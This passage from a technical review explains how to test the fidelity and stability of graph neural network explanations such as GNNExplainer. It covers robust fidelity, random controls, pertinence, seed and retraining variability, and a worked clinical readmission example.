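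A third run with everything hidden tests whether the model's output would be high even without the selected evidence. If the model returns 0.87, the selected evidence added only 0.01, and almost any other evidence might have done as well. If it returns 0.30, the selected evidence recovered nearly the whole prediction.

The names of these measures are not standard. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes versions called the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity, which count only changes of class. A fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.90 to 0.51 therefore counts as no change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for procedures that add or remove evidence gradually and track how fast the prediction changes. Because of these differences, anyone who reports a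 fidelity score should include the formula.

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two numbers into a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1-\mathrm{Fid}_-$. For the example, the score is 2 × 0.05 × 0.98 / (0.05 + 0.98), or about 0.10. A reader who saw only this score would conclude that the explanation had failed, although it did well on sufficiency and failed only on necessity.

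A negative $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ can also mislead. If a mask raises the predicted risk from 60% to 95%, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is −0.35. Under the rule that lower is better, this beats the score of 0 for a mask that reproduces the prediction exactly. The absolute difference is safer for predicted risks.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that an explanation consisting of the whole graph gets the best possible scores, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same size.

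### Links and modalities

With several inputs, the analyst can test one part at a time and leave the others complete. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the features of modality $k$. Write $x^{(k)}_{-S}$ for those features with the selected ones replaced by baseline values, and $x^{(k)}_{S}$ for those features with all the others replaced. Then

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+^{(k)} = f(x,E)-f\big(x^{(k)}_{-S},\,x^{(\text{others})},\,E\big),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-^{(k)} = f(x,E)-f\big(x^{(k)}_{S},\,x^{(\text{others})},\,E\big)$$

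For the links $E$ and the selected links $S_E$, all the features stay in place:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+^{(E)} = f(x,E)-f(x,E\setminus S_E),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-^{(E)} = f(x,E)-f(x,S_E)$$

Testing one part at a time can miss evidence that overlaps, so the analyst also needs to test the parts together. In the earlier example, where the records and the X-ray each add 3 to the model's total, removing either one lowers the predicted risk by 25 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 86, far more than the sum of the two separate drops.

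Retention tests, by contrast, can make nearly any small set of image features appear sufficient if the complete health records already support the prediction. Detecting this requires comparing the selected set with others of the same size.

### Inputs unlike the training data

MUTAG is a dataset of molecules with about 30 bonds each, and a nitro group is the accepted reason for one of its classes. Keeping only that group leaves two bonds. The model never trained on anything like this, so its output may be close to arbitrary. A patient record with ten lab results and 405 blanks poses the same problem.

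A removal test can make a bad explanation look good, because the model's output may collapse when the altered input is unusual, even if the removed evidence was unimportant.

To measure how serious the problem is, Zheng and colleagues used datasets in which a known pattern decides the class. They damaged the correct explanation to varying degrees by dropping some of its links and adding irrelevant ones. A good measure should get steadily worse as the damage grows, so $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ should have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. The ordinary measure's correlation had the wrong sign in four of eight combinations of model and dataset.

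They propose a gentler test. Let $R_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random sample that includes each link with probability $\alpha$. The robust measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)-f(G\setminus R_{\alpha_1}(S))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)-f(S\cup R_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus S))\big]$$

With their settings of $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, the removal run deletes about a tenth of the explanation and the retention run deletes about a tenth of everything else, so the graph stays close to the original in both. They average over 50 random samples for each test, so a case takes about 100 runs, which still takes little compute.

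The table gives the correlations for four of the eight combinations. GCN stands for graph convolutional network and GIN for graph isomorphism network; both are standard designs.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Robust $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |

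The robust version was almost perfect in seven of the eight. In the eighth, both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on that task. An analyst working with real patients has no known answer to compare with, so could not notice such a reversal.

Robust fidelity measures the effect of randomly removing some of an explanation's links, rather than all of them, so a low score doesn't show that the evidence was unnecessary. If an explanation has two links, both survive in 81% of the removal samples, and the measured effect is small however important they are. If any one of three links is enough for the prediction, the prediction changes only when all three are removed, which happens in one in a thousand samples. The score is still good for ranking explanations of similar size.

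### Retraining the model for the test

Another remedy is to train a model on masked inputs. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the researcher deletes the highlighted evidence from every training case, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) repeats two objections to retraining the model after deletion. Each explainer requires a new model, and the pattern of deletions can reveal the outcome. For example, if an explainer tends to highlight troponin for patients who die and sodium for patients who survive, a blank troponin field predicts death after the deletions. The retrained model can learn this and stay accurate, which makes it seem that the deleted evidence didn't matter.

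One alternative is to fine-tune the model once on inputs with random parts hidden. The test then removes a random share of the highlighted evidence, never hiding more of the input than was hidden during fine-tuning. The same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explainer, and because the deletions during fine-tuning are random, they carry no information about the outcome.

To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so that they knew the correct ranking. For Grad-CAM explanations on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the correlation for the removal test should again have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for the new method. ROAR almost exactly reversed the true order, and even the new method recovered it only partly. Most of the other comparisons were easier, and the new method usually scored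 −1.00 or close to it on those. These experiments covered images, sensor readings and text, but not graphs.

The main objection to fine-tuning is that it changes the model. A hospital wants to know why the model it uses predicted a high risk for a patient, and a fine-tuned copy may rely on different evidence. A team that is still building its model can avoid having two versions by hiding random parts of the input during the original training.

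### From a soft mask to a short list

GNNExplainer optimises a soft mask, but doctors see a short list. The list can fail even when the soft mask preserves the prediction.

Suppose Ana has ten neighbours instead of one, each with a creatinine of 2.0. Her value after one round is still 1.5, with 0.5 from her own creatinine and 0.1 through each link. If every link scores 0.73, her value is 0.5 + 0.73 = 1.23, just above the 1.2 threshold, so the flag stays. If the analyst keeps only the top three links at full strength, her value falls to 0.8 and the flag disappears.

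"Keeps only three" can be read in more than one way. The calculation above sets seven messages to zero but still divides by ten neighbours. If the software instead deletes the seven links and averages over the remaining three neighbours, the average is 2.0 again, Ana's value returns to 1.5 and the flag comes back. Because the kind of deletion can change the result for the same patient and list, a fidelity report should state which kind the analyst used.

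Himmelhuber and colleagues found that cutting the mask to a hard list changed the predicted class for 19% of explanations on one dataset, which suggests that the cut is a problem in practice. The remedy is to test the hard list that readers will see, at more than one length.

In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) averaged $\mathrm{Fid}_+-\mathrm{Fid}_-$ over five sparsity levels. Across ten datasets and two kinds of model, GNNExplainer scored between −0.2% and 29.5%, while their own method, SeeExplainer, scored between 39% and 96%. They argue that scoring links one by one misses groups of links that matter together, such as the bonds of a nitro group.

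That argument is reasonable, but the comparison favours SeeExplainer. It chooses parts of the graph by measuring how far the output falls when each is missing, which is nearly what the test measures. It also returns the same subgraph at every sparsity level, so its explanations may differ in size from those of the other methods. Without a random baseline, it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad.

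### Masks that steer the model

The optimiser can also find a mask that produces the right label for the wrong reason. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) give a simple demonstration in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, using a synthetic dataset in which a small pattern of links decides the class. Their model classified one graph correctly when every link had full strength. It switched to the wrong class when they set the links in the pattern to 0.9 and the others to 0.3, although no link was missing and the weights favoured the right evidence.

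If weights alone can push a prediction away from the correct label, they can presumably push it toward a label too, and GNNExplainer searches for weights that do this. It may settle on a combination that works because the model behaves oddly on half-strength links, not because those links supported the original prediction. In that case, a good retention score for the soft mask shows only that the optimiser found weights that preserve the prediction.

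One check is to run the explainer again with the opposite class as its target. Suppose the model predicts readmission, and one mask brings the probability of readmission to 0.95 while another of the same size brings the probability of no readmission to 0.95. High retention is then easy to get for this patient, so it provides little evidence about what drove the original prediction. Some success with the opposite class is normal because most patients have evidence on both sides. The useful comparison is therefore how much higher a probability the explainer can reach for the predicted class than for the opposite class.

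Chen and colleagues' own remedy is STORE, short for graph explanation with stochastic re-weighting. It trains a surrogate, a second model that can cope with weighted links, and explains that model instead. Each round has four steps:

1. Run an explainer and select a generous share of the top links, 90% in the first round.
2. Copy each training graph, giving the selected links random weights from a higher range and the others random weights from a lower range.
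3. Train the surrogate on the original graphs and the weighted copies.
4. Explain the surrogate, and start the next round with a smaller share of links.

They use at most three rounds. GNNExplainer gained little. With a GCN, its AUROC against the known answers rose from 0.707 to 0.720 on MUTAG and from 0.515 to 0.528 on the synthetic dataset, but fell from 0.604 to 0.595 on a third. The standard deviation across ten runs was up to 0.11, so most of these changes could be noise. PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for many graphs, gained much more, rising from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG. Its robust fidelity also improved, with $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ rising from 0.042 to 0.060 and $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ falling from 0.063 to 0.041.

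On two of the three timed datasets, one round took about as long as training the original model and explainer. A more serious problem is that the surrogate's predictions can differ from the original model's. The two agreed on 94% of test graphs in the synthetic dataset but only 80% in MUTAG, so for about one MUTAG molecule in five, STORE would explain a prediction that the original model never made. The surrogate also learns from the true labels rather than the original model's outputs, which is a drawback for an analyst investigating a mistake.

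Chen and colleagues prove that the surrogate and the original model share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each case has a single correct explanation. Medical data often breaks the second condition because so much of it is redundant. They studied only the classification of whole graphs and left predictions about single nodes, such as patients in a patient graph, to future research. Anyone who adapts STORE to patient graphs should at least confirm that the surrogate agrees with the original model about the patient being explained, and then run the fidelity test on the original.

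### Why random controls matter

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, compared explanation methods with random explanations on nine real-world datasets. For each explanation, they measured the distance between the model's outputs on the full and masked inputs, then averaged it over the original case and slightly altered copies. Random explanations, especially random sets of links, did about as well as established methods on this measure, and sometimes better.

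A random control also reduces the off-distribution problem. If the analyst hides 20 highlighted features in one run and 20 random ones in another, both inputs depart from the training data to roughly the same degree, so the difference between the two predictions better reflects the importance of the highlighted features. Some of the problem remains because highlighted links are often close together and random ones may not be, so hiding them can distort the graph differently.

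In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a benchmark. They tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about 2 million explanations. The tasks came from five non-clinical datasets: paper citations, software developers, films and two synthetic graphs.

Their measure, pertinence, works on the order of the scores. The analyst removes the highest-scoring link, then the next, and records the model's output after each step. For features, each step replaces a value with the corresponding value from a typical case that has a different prediction, which is more realistic than zero. The steps continue until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. The analyst then does the same in random order. With $K$ steps, the score against one random order is

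$$p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1\big[C_{\text{explainer}}(k)<C_{\text{random}}(k)\big]$$

where $C(k)$ is the output after $k$ steps. The final score averages this over 30 to 100 random orders. Suppose the outputs are 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in the explainer's order and 0.85, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.45 in a random one. The explainer's order is strictly lower at three of the four steps, so it scores 0.75.

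The third step is a tie, and ties count as failures. An explainer no better than random should therefore score 0.5 if there are no ties and less if there are some. Ana's original graph has only one link, so the explainer's order and every random order are identical, and pertinence is 0 even though the link is necessary for her flag. Patients with few neighbours will tend to get low scores for this reason alone.

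GNNExplainer's average scores were:

| Task | Feature pertinence | Link pertinence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Predicting a number for nodes | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Classifying links | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Predicting a number for links | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Node classification is the closest match to predicting readmission in a patient graph. On that task, GNNExplainer ranked features far better than chance but links only barely better. Ties probably don't explain the low link score. The best method in the benchmark scored 0.87 on the same links, so at most about 13% of its comparisons could have been ties. If the other methods had a similar tie rate, chance would be around 0.44, and GNNExplainer scored only 0.10 above that.

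Nerini and colleagues blame noise from random perturbations, arguing that GNNExplainer has no access to the model's internals. But GNNExplainer learns its masks from the model's gradients, and the same procedure did well on features.

The feature score may be inflated, though. In two of the three classification datasets, most features are zero for any one node. PyTorch Geometric, on which the benchmark's software builds, gives these features a score of zero, which ranks them last. A random order uses many of its steps on them, so ranking the nonzero features first, in any order, could beat it. The other explainers' results are consistent with this. Plain gradients scored 0.61 on features, while gradients multiplied by the feature's value, which also put zeros last, scored 0.94. Health records are just as sparse, so a stricter control would shuffle only the patient's nonzero features.

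These results are a good reason to judge the two masks separately. Nerini and colleagues recommend a pertinence of at least 0.6. The feature score of 0.90 and the link score of 0.54 average 0.72, so an explanation whose links are almost in random order would pass on a combined score. In the readmission display, this would mean trusting the panel of similar patients because the list of lab results was good. The two scores also can't show whether the model relied more on features or on links, because each only compares orderings of the same kind of item.

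### A separate mask for each view

Nerini and colleagues' graphs each have one kind of link. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (Jiang, Ding et al., 2026) studies models that handle several kinds of link separately. A meta-path is a sequence of link types, such as film–actor–film, which joins two films that share an actor. Each meta-path gives its own graph, so film–director–film gives a second graph over the same films. The model processes each graph separately and then combines the results, much as late fusion does. In a hospital, one graph might join patients who share a drug and another those who share a diagnosis.

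Jiang and Ding gave each of the two graphs its own edge mask and learned the masks together, because merging the graphs before explaining the prediction would hide which kind of link mattered. Their method measures the importance of a whole graph by hiding it and leaving the other complete. They also compared every explanation with a random mask of the same type and sparsity.

The test covers three datasets and two models. HAN learns a weight for each neighbour, while HAN-GCN replaces that step with a standard GCN. The table compares GNNExplainer with random masks over links and features. All scores are percentages averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

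| Dataset and model | $1-\mathrm{Fid}_-$, GNNExplainer | $1-\mathrm{Fid}_-$, random | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, GNNExplainer | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, HAN | 88.2 | 85.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| ACM, HAN-GCN | 60.6 | 72.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| DBLP, HAN | 95.6 | 78.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| DBLP, HAN-GCN | 71.6 | 93.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| IMDB, HAN | 68.8 | 56.8 | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| IMDB, HAN-GCN | 65.2 | 60.8 | 5.2 | 14.0 |

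GNNExplainer beat the random mask on retention in four of the six settings, but never on removal. This fits its loss function, which measures only sufficiency. Jiang and Ding describe its performance on HAN as strong, which is fair for sufficiency but not for necessity.

They attribute the poor results on HAN-GCN to the gap between soft and hard masks, and think the GCN's way of averaging neighbours widens that gap. This is plausible, given how much the choice of average mattered for Ana, but they don't report the fidelity of the soft masks, which would test the explanation directly.

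Attention weights can't replace these tests. Both models learn a weight for each meta-path, which many readers would take as the importance of that kind of link. Jiang and Ding compared these weights with gradient-based importance scores across 100 training runs. For HAN, the rank correlation was 0.87 on the film dataset but 0.07 on DBLP, where it wasn't statistically significant. Attention weights in a multimodal model, such as "70% attention to X-rays", need the same check.

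They also retrained models on the parts of the graph that a gradient method had highlighted. With HAN-GCN on the film data, the original model performed worse on the reduced graph, but a model retrained on that graph regained the lost performance and sometimes did better than the original had on the full graph. The highlighted parts therefore contained useful information but, as with the X-ray ablation, retraining can't show whether the original model had used it.

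### A protocol for two modalities

The following procedure suits a model that combines health records, X-rays and a patient graph.

1. Choose the output before looking at any explanation. For a clinical risk, use the risk itself and not the predicted class.
2. Choose a baseline for each modality, preferably values from real patients with similar records. Decide whether removing a link means silencing its message or deleting it from the graph.
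3. Cut each mask to the hard list that readers will see, such as 20 record features, 20 image features and 5 links.
4. Run the model on the full input and with everything hidden.
5. Test removal and retention for the record features, the image features and the links, leaving the other parts complete each time. Then test all three lists together.
6. Repeat every test with 100 random lists of the same length from the same part. Draw features from those that differ from their baseline, and links from the patient's computation graph.
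7. Repeat the comparison with robust fidelity, and at half and double the list length. If the verdict changes, report that.
8. Run the explainer with the opposite class as its target, and compare retention at the same length.

Steps 4 to 6 require 810 model runs per patient and no gradients. If 3 of the 100 random lists do at least as well as the explanation, a random list would do this well about 4% of the time (4/101). One patient is weak evidence about the method, so the analyst should repeat the test on many. Nerini and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 cases for a first assessment and at least 200 before clinical or commercial use.

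The results for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.70 might look like this, with the middle 90% of the random lists in brackets:

| Part | Risk without the list | Risk with only the list from that part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record features | 0.48 (0.62–0.71) | 0.69 (0.41–0.60) | Necessary and sufficient, beyond chance |
| Image features | 0.69 (0.67–0.71) | 0.70 (0.68–0.71) | No better than random |
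| Links | 0.66 (0.58–0.69) | 0.70 (0.60–0.68) | Sufficient beyond chance, but not necessary |

The risk stayed at 0.70 with either the selected image features or random ones, because the complete records and links were enough to maintain the prediction. Without the controls, the selected image features would have looked perfectly sufficient. For this patient, the analyst could show the record features as evidence behind the prediction and the neighbours as supporting evidence, and should leave out the image features.

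## Testing whether the explanation is repeatable

GNNExplainer starts each optimisation from random numbers, so two runs on the same patient can list different lab results and different neighbours, and both lists may pass the fidelity tests. How much the difference matters depends on its cause and on what the reader wants to conclude from the list.

### Four tests that share one name

Researchers use "stability" for several tests. Nerini and colleagues use it for agreement between repeated runs on the same input. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) uses it for resistance to changes in the graph. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses it for agreement between models trained from different random seeds.

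| Test | What the analyst changes | What a new disagreement can mean |
|---|---|---|
| New explainer seeds | The random starting values of the mask | Several explanations fit equally well, or the optimisation stopped too early |
| Changed input | A few links, or lab values by a small amount | The model uses different evidence for nearly identical patients |
| Retrained model | The model's starting weights, sometimes its training data | Equally accurate models use different evidence |
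| Changed architecture | The type of network | The design affects which evidence the model uses |

The noise from the first test also affects the other three. If two runs on the same model share only half their links, the same overlap between two different models is no evidence that the models differ. Verma and colleagues therefore measure the spread between seeds before they compare methods.

When testing STORE, Chen and colleagues noticed that the GNN can vary a lot with its starting weights. They trained both the GNN and the explainer under ten seeds, whereas earlier researchers had trained one GNN and varied only the explainer. Varying both gives a fairer average, but it can't show which of the two caused a disagreement between runs.

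### Why two runs differ

Suppose a patient has two neighbours whose data carry the same information. Their links have scores $a$ and $b$, and the model's logit, the number that the sigmoid turns into a risk, is $2(a+b)-1$. The size penalty is $0.5(a+b)$. With $s=a+b$, the loss is

$$L(s)=-\log\sigma(2s-1)+0.5\,s$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2\big(1-\sigma(2s-1)\big)+0.5=0\ \Rightarrow\ \sigma(2s-1)=0.75\ \Rightarrow\ s=\frac{1+\ln 3}{2}\approx 1.05$$

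The loss depends only on the sum of the two links' scores, so every way of splitting 1.05 between them gives the same loss of 0.81. The scores could be 1 and 0.05, 0.05 and 1, or about 0.52 each.

The entropy penalty partly breaks this tie. If it adds 0.1 times the entropy of each score, the penalty is 0.14 for the even split and only 0.02 for the lopsided ones. The optimiser then pushes one link toward 1 and the other toward 0, but the loss is the same whichever link it pushes up. The link that starts with a slightly higher score will usually end near 1, and a different seed may reverse the result.

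With PyTorch Geometric's default size penalty of 0.005 instead of 0.5, both links would stay in the mask, as they did for Ben. The random start then matters when the analyst cuts the mask to a short list. In a graph of three patients, the random starting values vary nearly as much as 100 steps can move them, so the final order can mostly reflect the starting order. If Ben's list has only one neighbour, it will often be Ana, even though Carl contributes much more.

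Correlated lab tests can make the explanation vary between runs. Creatinine and urea usually rise together, so if either is enough to support a prediction, one run may list creatinine and the next may list urea. Urea also rises with dehydration and bleeding in the gut, so a doctor who saw only the second list might look for the wrong problem.

If $a$ and $b$ are scores for a whole X-ray and a whole health record that both show heart failure, one run would suggest that the model relied on the image and another that it relied on the record. Scoring each feature separately makes this flip less likely, because their random starting values average out. Each feature score starts within about 0.025 of 0.5, while the average over 415 record features starts within about 0.001 of 0.5.

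The balance between modalities then depends more on the penalties, which are the same in every run. In the readmission example, the penalty on each image feature was about 2.5 times weaker than on each record feature. Ten runs could all give the X-ray the most weight just because they share that setting, so an analyst should vary the penalty weights as well as the seed before calling the balance repeatable.

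Redundancy of this kind is common, at least in benchmark data. *Zorro* (2021) found between 2 and 10 explanations of the same prediction for about half of the 300 nodes studied. Each explanation met the required fidelity, and no two explanations of a node shared any element. Allowing overlap would presumably yield more explanations.

### How much the lists overlap

The usual measure for comparing two lists is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten links that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

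In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran each explainer with three seeds on the same trained model and compared the ten highest-scoring links from each run. The table shows the average of the three comparisons. RCExplainer, another method in the benchmark, learns from many graphs instead of starting afresh on each one.

| Dataset | Average links per graph | Overlap by chance | GNNExplainer | RCExplainer |
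|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| IMDB-B (film casts) | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Kosan and colleagues summarise GNNExplainer's overlap as around 0.5, which is close to the average of 0.46, but the range is wide. About nine of the ten links recur at an overlap of 0.80, and about three at 0.18.

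Much of the range comes from the size of the graphs. Two random lists of $k$ items from $n$ candidates have an expected overlap of roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{k}{2n-k}$$

The chance column applies this formula to the average graph, counting each link once. It is only a rough guide for small molecules, because a graph with ten links or fewer always scores 1. One correction for chance is $(J-J_{\text{chance}})/(1-J_{\text{chance}})$, which is 0 for random lists and 1 for identical ones. After this correction, GNNExplainer scores about 0.35 on both MUTAG and Mutagenicity, although its uncorrected score is higher on MUTAG.

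The links in the explanations changed between seeds, but the quality of the explanations barely did. Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist and that a single one is incomplete. They attribute the differences to the non-convex loss, which can leave an optimiser stuck in different local minima. That may be part of the cause, but the two-neighbour example shows that explanations can differ even when the loss is convex. Before the entropy penalty is added, the loss in that example is convex in the two scores and still has a line of minima, so a better optimiser would not make the answer unique.

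Explainers built into the model can have a related problem, which is the subject of *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026).

### Why another benchmark reports 0.96

Nerini and colleagues also repeated GNNExplainer on the same inputs, and its average stability was between 0.96 and 0.99 for links and features on every task. This seems to contradict an overlap of 0.46. The datasets differ, but so does the measure. It compares all the soft scores at once, without cutting them to a list. For two masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the same computation graph, scaled to length 1, the stability is

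$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert\frac{m_1}{\lVert m_1\rVert}-\frac{m_2}{\lVert m_2\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Suppose one run gives two links scores of 0.52 and 0.48, and the next gives them 0.48 and 0.52. If each run lists only its top-scoring link, the two lists have no link in common and their Jaccard index is 0, but the stability of the soft masks is 0.96.

The appendix to the benchmark describes a stability of 0 as completely random, but GNNExplainer's stability can't fall below 0.29, even for masks that have no link in common, because its scores are never negative. Unrelated masks usually have a far higher stability. For scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average product of two scores is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between two long masks is close to 3/4. Their stability is then $1-\tfrac12\sqrt{2-2\times 0.75}\approx 0.65$.

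| Two masks with no relation to each other | Stability |
|---|---|
| No item in common | 0.29 |
| Random scores between 0 and 1 | 0.65 |
| Random scores between 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.82 |
| PyTorch Geometric feature masks before any training | 0.96 |

The third row uses the range that most scores reach under the default settings, and it already passes the 0.80 minimum that Nerini and colleagues recommend. The last row matches GNNExplainer's result for features, which was 0.96 or 0.97 on every task.

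The trained masks may still have been related. Training spreads the scores out, and if they had spread widely, a stability of 0.96 would indicate real agreement. But the number can't be interpreted without knowing the spread. Rank correlation avoids this problem by comparing only the order of the scores, and it averages 0 for unrelated masks. In the example with 0.52 and 0.48, it is −1.

More optimisation steps can help separate the possible causes of disagreement between runs. If the runs differ because the optimiser stopped too early, their lists should become more alike after 1,000 steps. If they differ because two links are interchangeable, the link that already scored higher in each run will move further ahead of the other. In the extreme case, the two runs' masks become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the stability of the soft scores falls from 0.96 to 0.29.

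### Small changes to the input

A patient graph changes even when the patient doesn't, because every new admission can replace one of the ten most similar patients. An explanation produced on Tuesday may therefore use a slightly different graph from Monday's. If the prediction stays the same, a useful explanation should too.

Kosan and colleagues added random links to graphs and compared the top ten links before and after. GNNExplainer was consistently less stable than methods that learn from many graphs, and the problem was worse in the dense IMDB-B graphs. They also altered the features of 10% to 50% of the nodes, changing continuous features by at most a tenth of their standard deviation. For blood sodium with a standard deviation of 4 mmol/L, that would be at most 0.4 mmol/L, a difference no doctor would act on. GNNExplainer was the least stable method on both datasets they plotted for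 this test.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, looked for small changes to a graph that leave the prediction correct but alter the explanation. They found such changes for several explainers, and changing only two links could replace most of the links in an explanation. Random changes had a smaller effect, replacing 21% to 35% of GNNExplainer's selected links on the three real-world datasets.

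Some of that effect is probably seed noise. On MUTAG, random changes to the graph replaced 35% of the selected links. The overlap of 0.57 in the earlier benchmark means that about 27% of the links changed on a rerun with the same graph. The two studies used different models and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that random changes to the graph had little more effect than rerunning the explainer. The deliberately chosen changes replaced up to 65% of the links on the same dataset, which is much harder to attribute to seeds.

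Using the same seed before and after altering the graph doesn't fully remove the noise, because adding or deleting a link can change which random starting value each of the other links receives. It is safer to run several seeds on the original graph and several on the altered one, then compare how much the explanations overlap within each group with how much they overlap between the groups.

An explanation should sometimes change. If a creatinine result goes from 1.1 to 1.3 and the predicted risk jumps from 30% to 60%, the doctor needs a new explanation. So the test is informative only for altered copies whose predicted risk stays close to the original, for instance within two percentage points.

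### Retrained and redesigned models

If a hospital retrains its model and the explanations change, the explainer may have done nothing wrong. *Can we Agree?* describes the reason, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect after a film that tells of one crime from four perspectives. With $L$ for the loss, $f^*$ for the best model in a class $F$ and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance, the Rashomon set in *Can we Agree?* (2023) is

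$$R=\{f\in F: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

These models perform about equally well but may base their predictions on different features. One could rely on the X-ray and another on the list of medications, so faithful explanations of the two would differ. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member" of the set. The paper cites Brunet and colleagues (2022), who found that models with nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs.

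Measuring this effect requires an explainer that adds no random noise. Sahoo and Mishra used Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along the path from a baseline to the input and returns the same scores every time. They trained each model with five seeds that set the starting weights and the data split. For each class, they averaged the scores over ten varied examples and compared the top 20 features across seeds.

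The overlap ranged from 0.90 for a GCN on one set of scientific papers to 0.11 for a graph attention network on another. About 19 of the 20 features recur after retraining in the first case, and about 4 in the second. Even 4 is far more than chance would produce with thousands of candidate words, but it is too few to support a claim that these features define the class. Explanations of individual patients would probably vary more, because they don't average over examples.

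Explanations that name groups of features tend to be more repeatable than those that name single features or nodes. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares gradient explanations of vehicle-routing models across four retrained copies. The most important node was the same in about half of the pairs of copies. The most important family of features was the same in 95% to 99% of pairs for one design, but in only about 63% for some others. For a patient, an explanation that names "kidney function" is likely to survive retraining more often than one that names "creatinine". Part of this improvement comes from having fewer options, since two models would agree half the time if the top modality for each were chosen at random from two.

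Sahoo and Mishra compare architectures by counting the features that rank in the top 20 for at least three of four network types, then dividing by 20. Kosan and colleagues compare explanations of three other network types with those of a GCN. They conclude that stability across architectures is the hardest kind to achieve, but their seed results suggest a different interpretation for GNNExplainer.

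| Dataset | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.72 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.37–0.42 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.26–0.33 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.79 | 0.49–0.53 |

A new seed alone lowered GNNExplainer's overlap almost as much as changing the architecture did. RCExplainer's overlap started much higher and fell sharply when the architecture changed, which is better evidence that the networks use different links. If the GNNExplainer runs on different networks shared a seed, they also shared starting values, which would have raised their overlap.

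A researcher who wants to say that certain genes or brain regions matter in a disease needs explanations that agree across architectures, because the claim is about the disease rather than one model. A hospital that wants to know why its own model flagged a patient doesn't need that agreement.

### Parts that the model cannot tell apart

Two pieces of evidence can be exactly interchangeable. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, two nitro groups sit at opposite ends of a ring, and swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. A GNN must therefore give the same output whichever group the explanation keeps.

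*Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) studied 25 molecules with two such groups. In the most extreme case, GNNExplainer gave one group a total score of 3.515 and the other 1.198, although the model's outputs for the two were identical to the last bit. The ten highest-scoring links included one group and omitted the other in 6 of the 25 molecules. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be from 11.5% to 43.4%.

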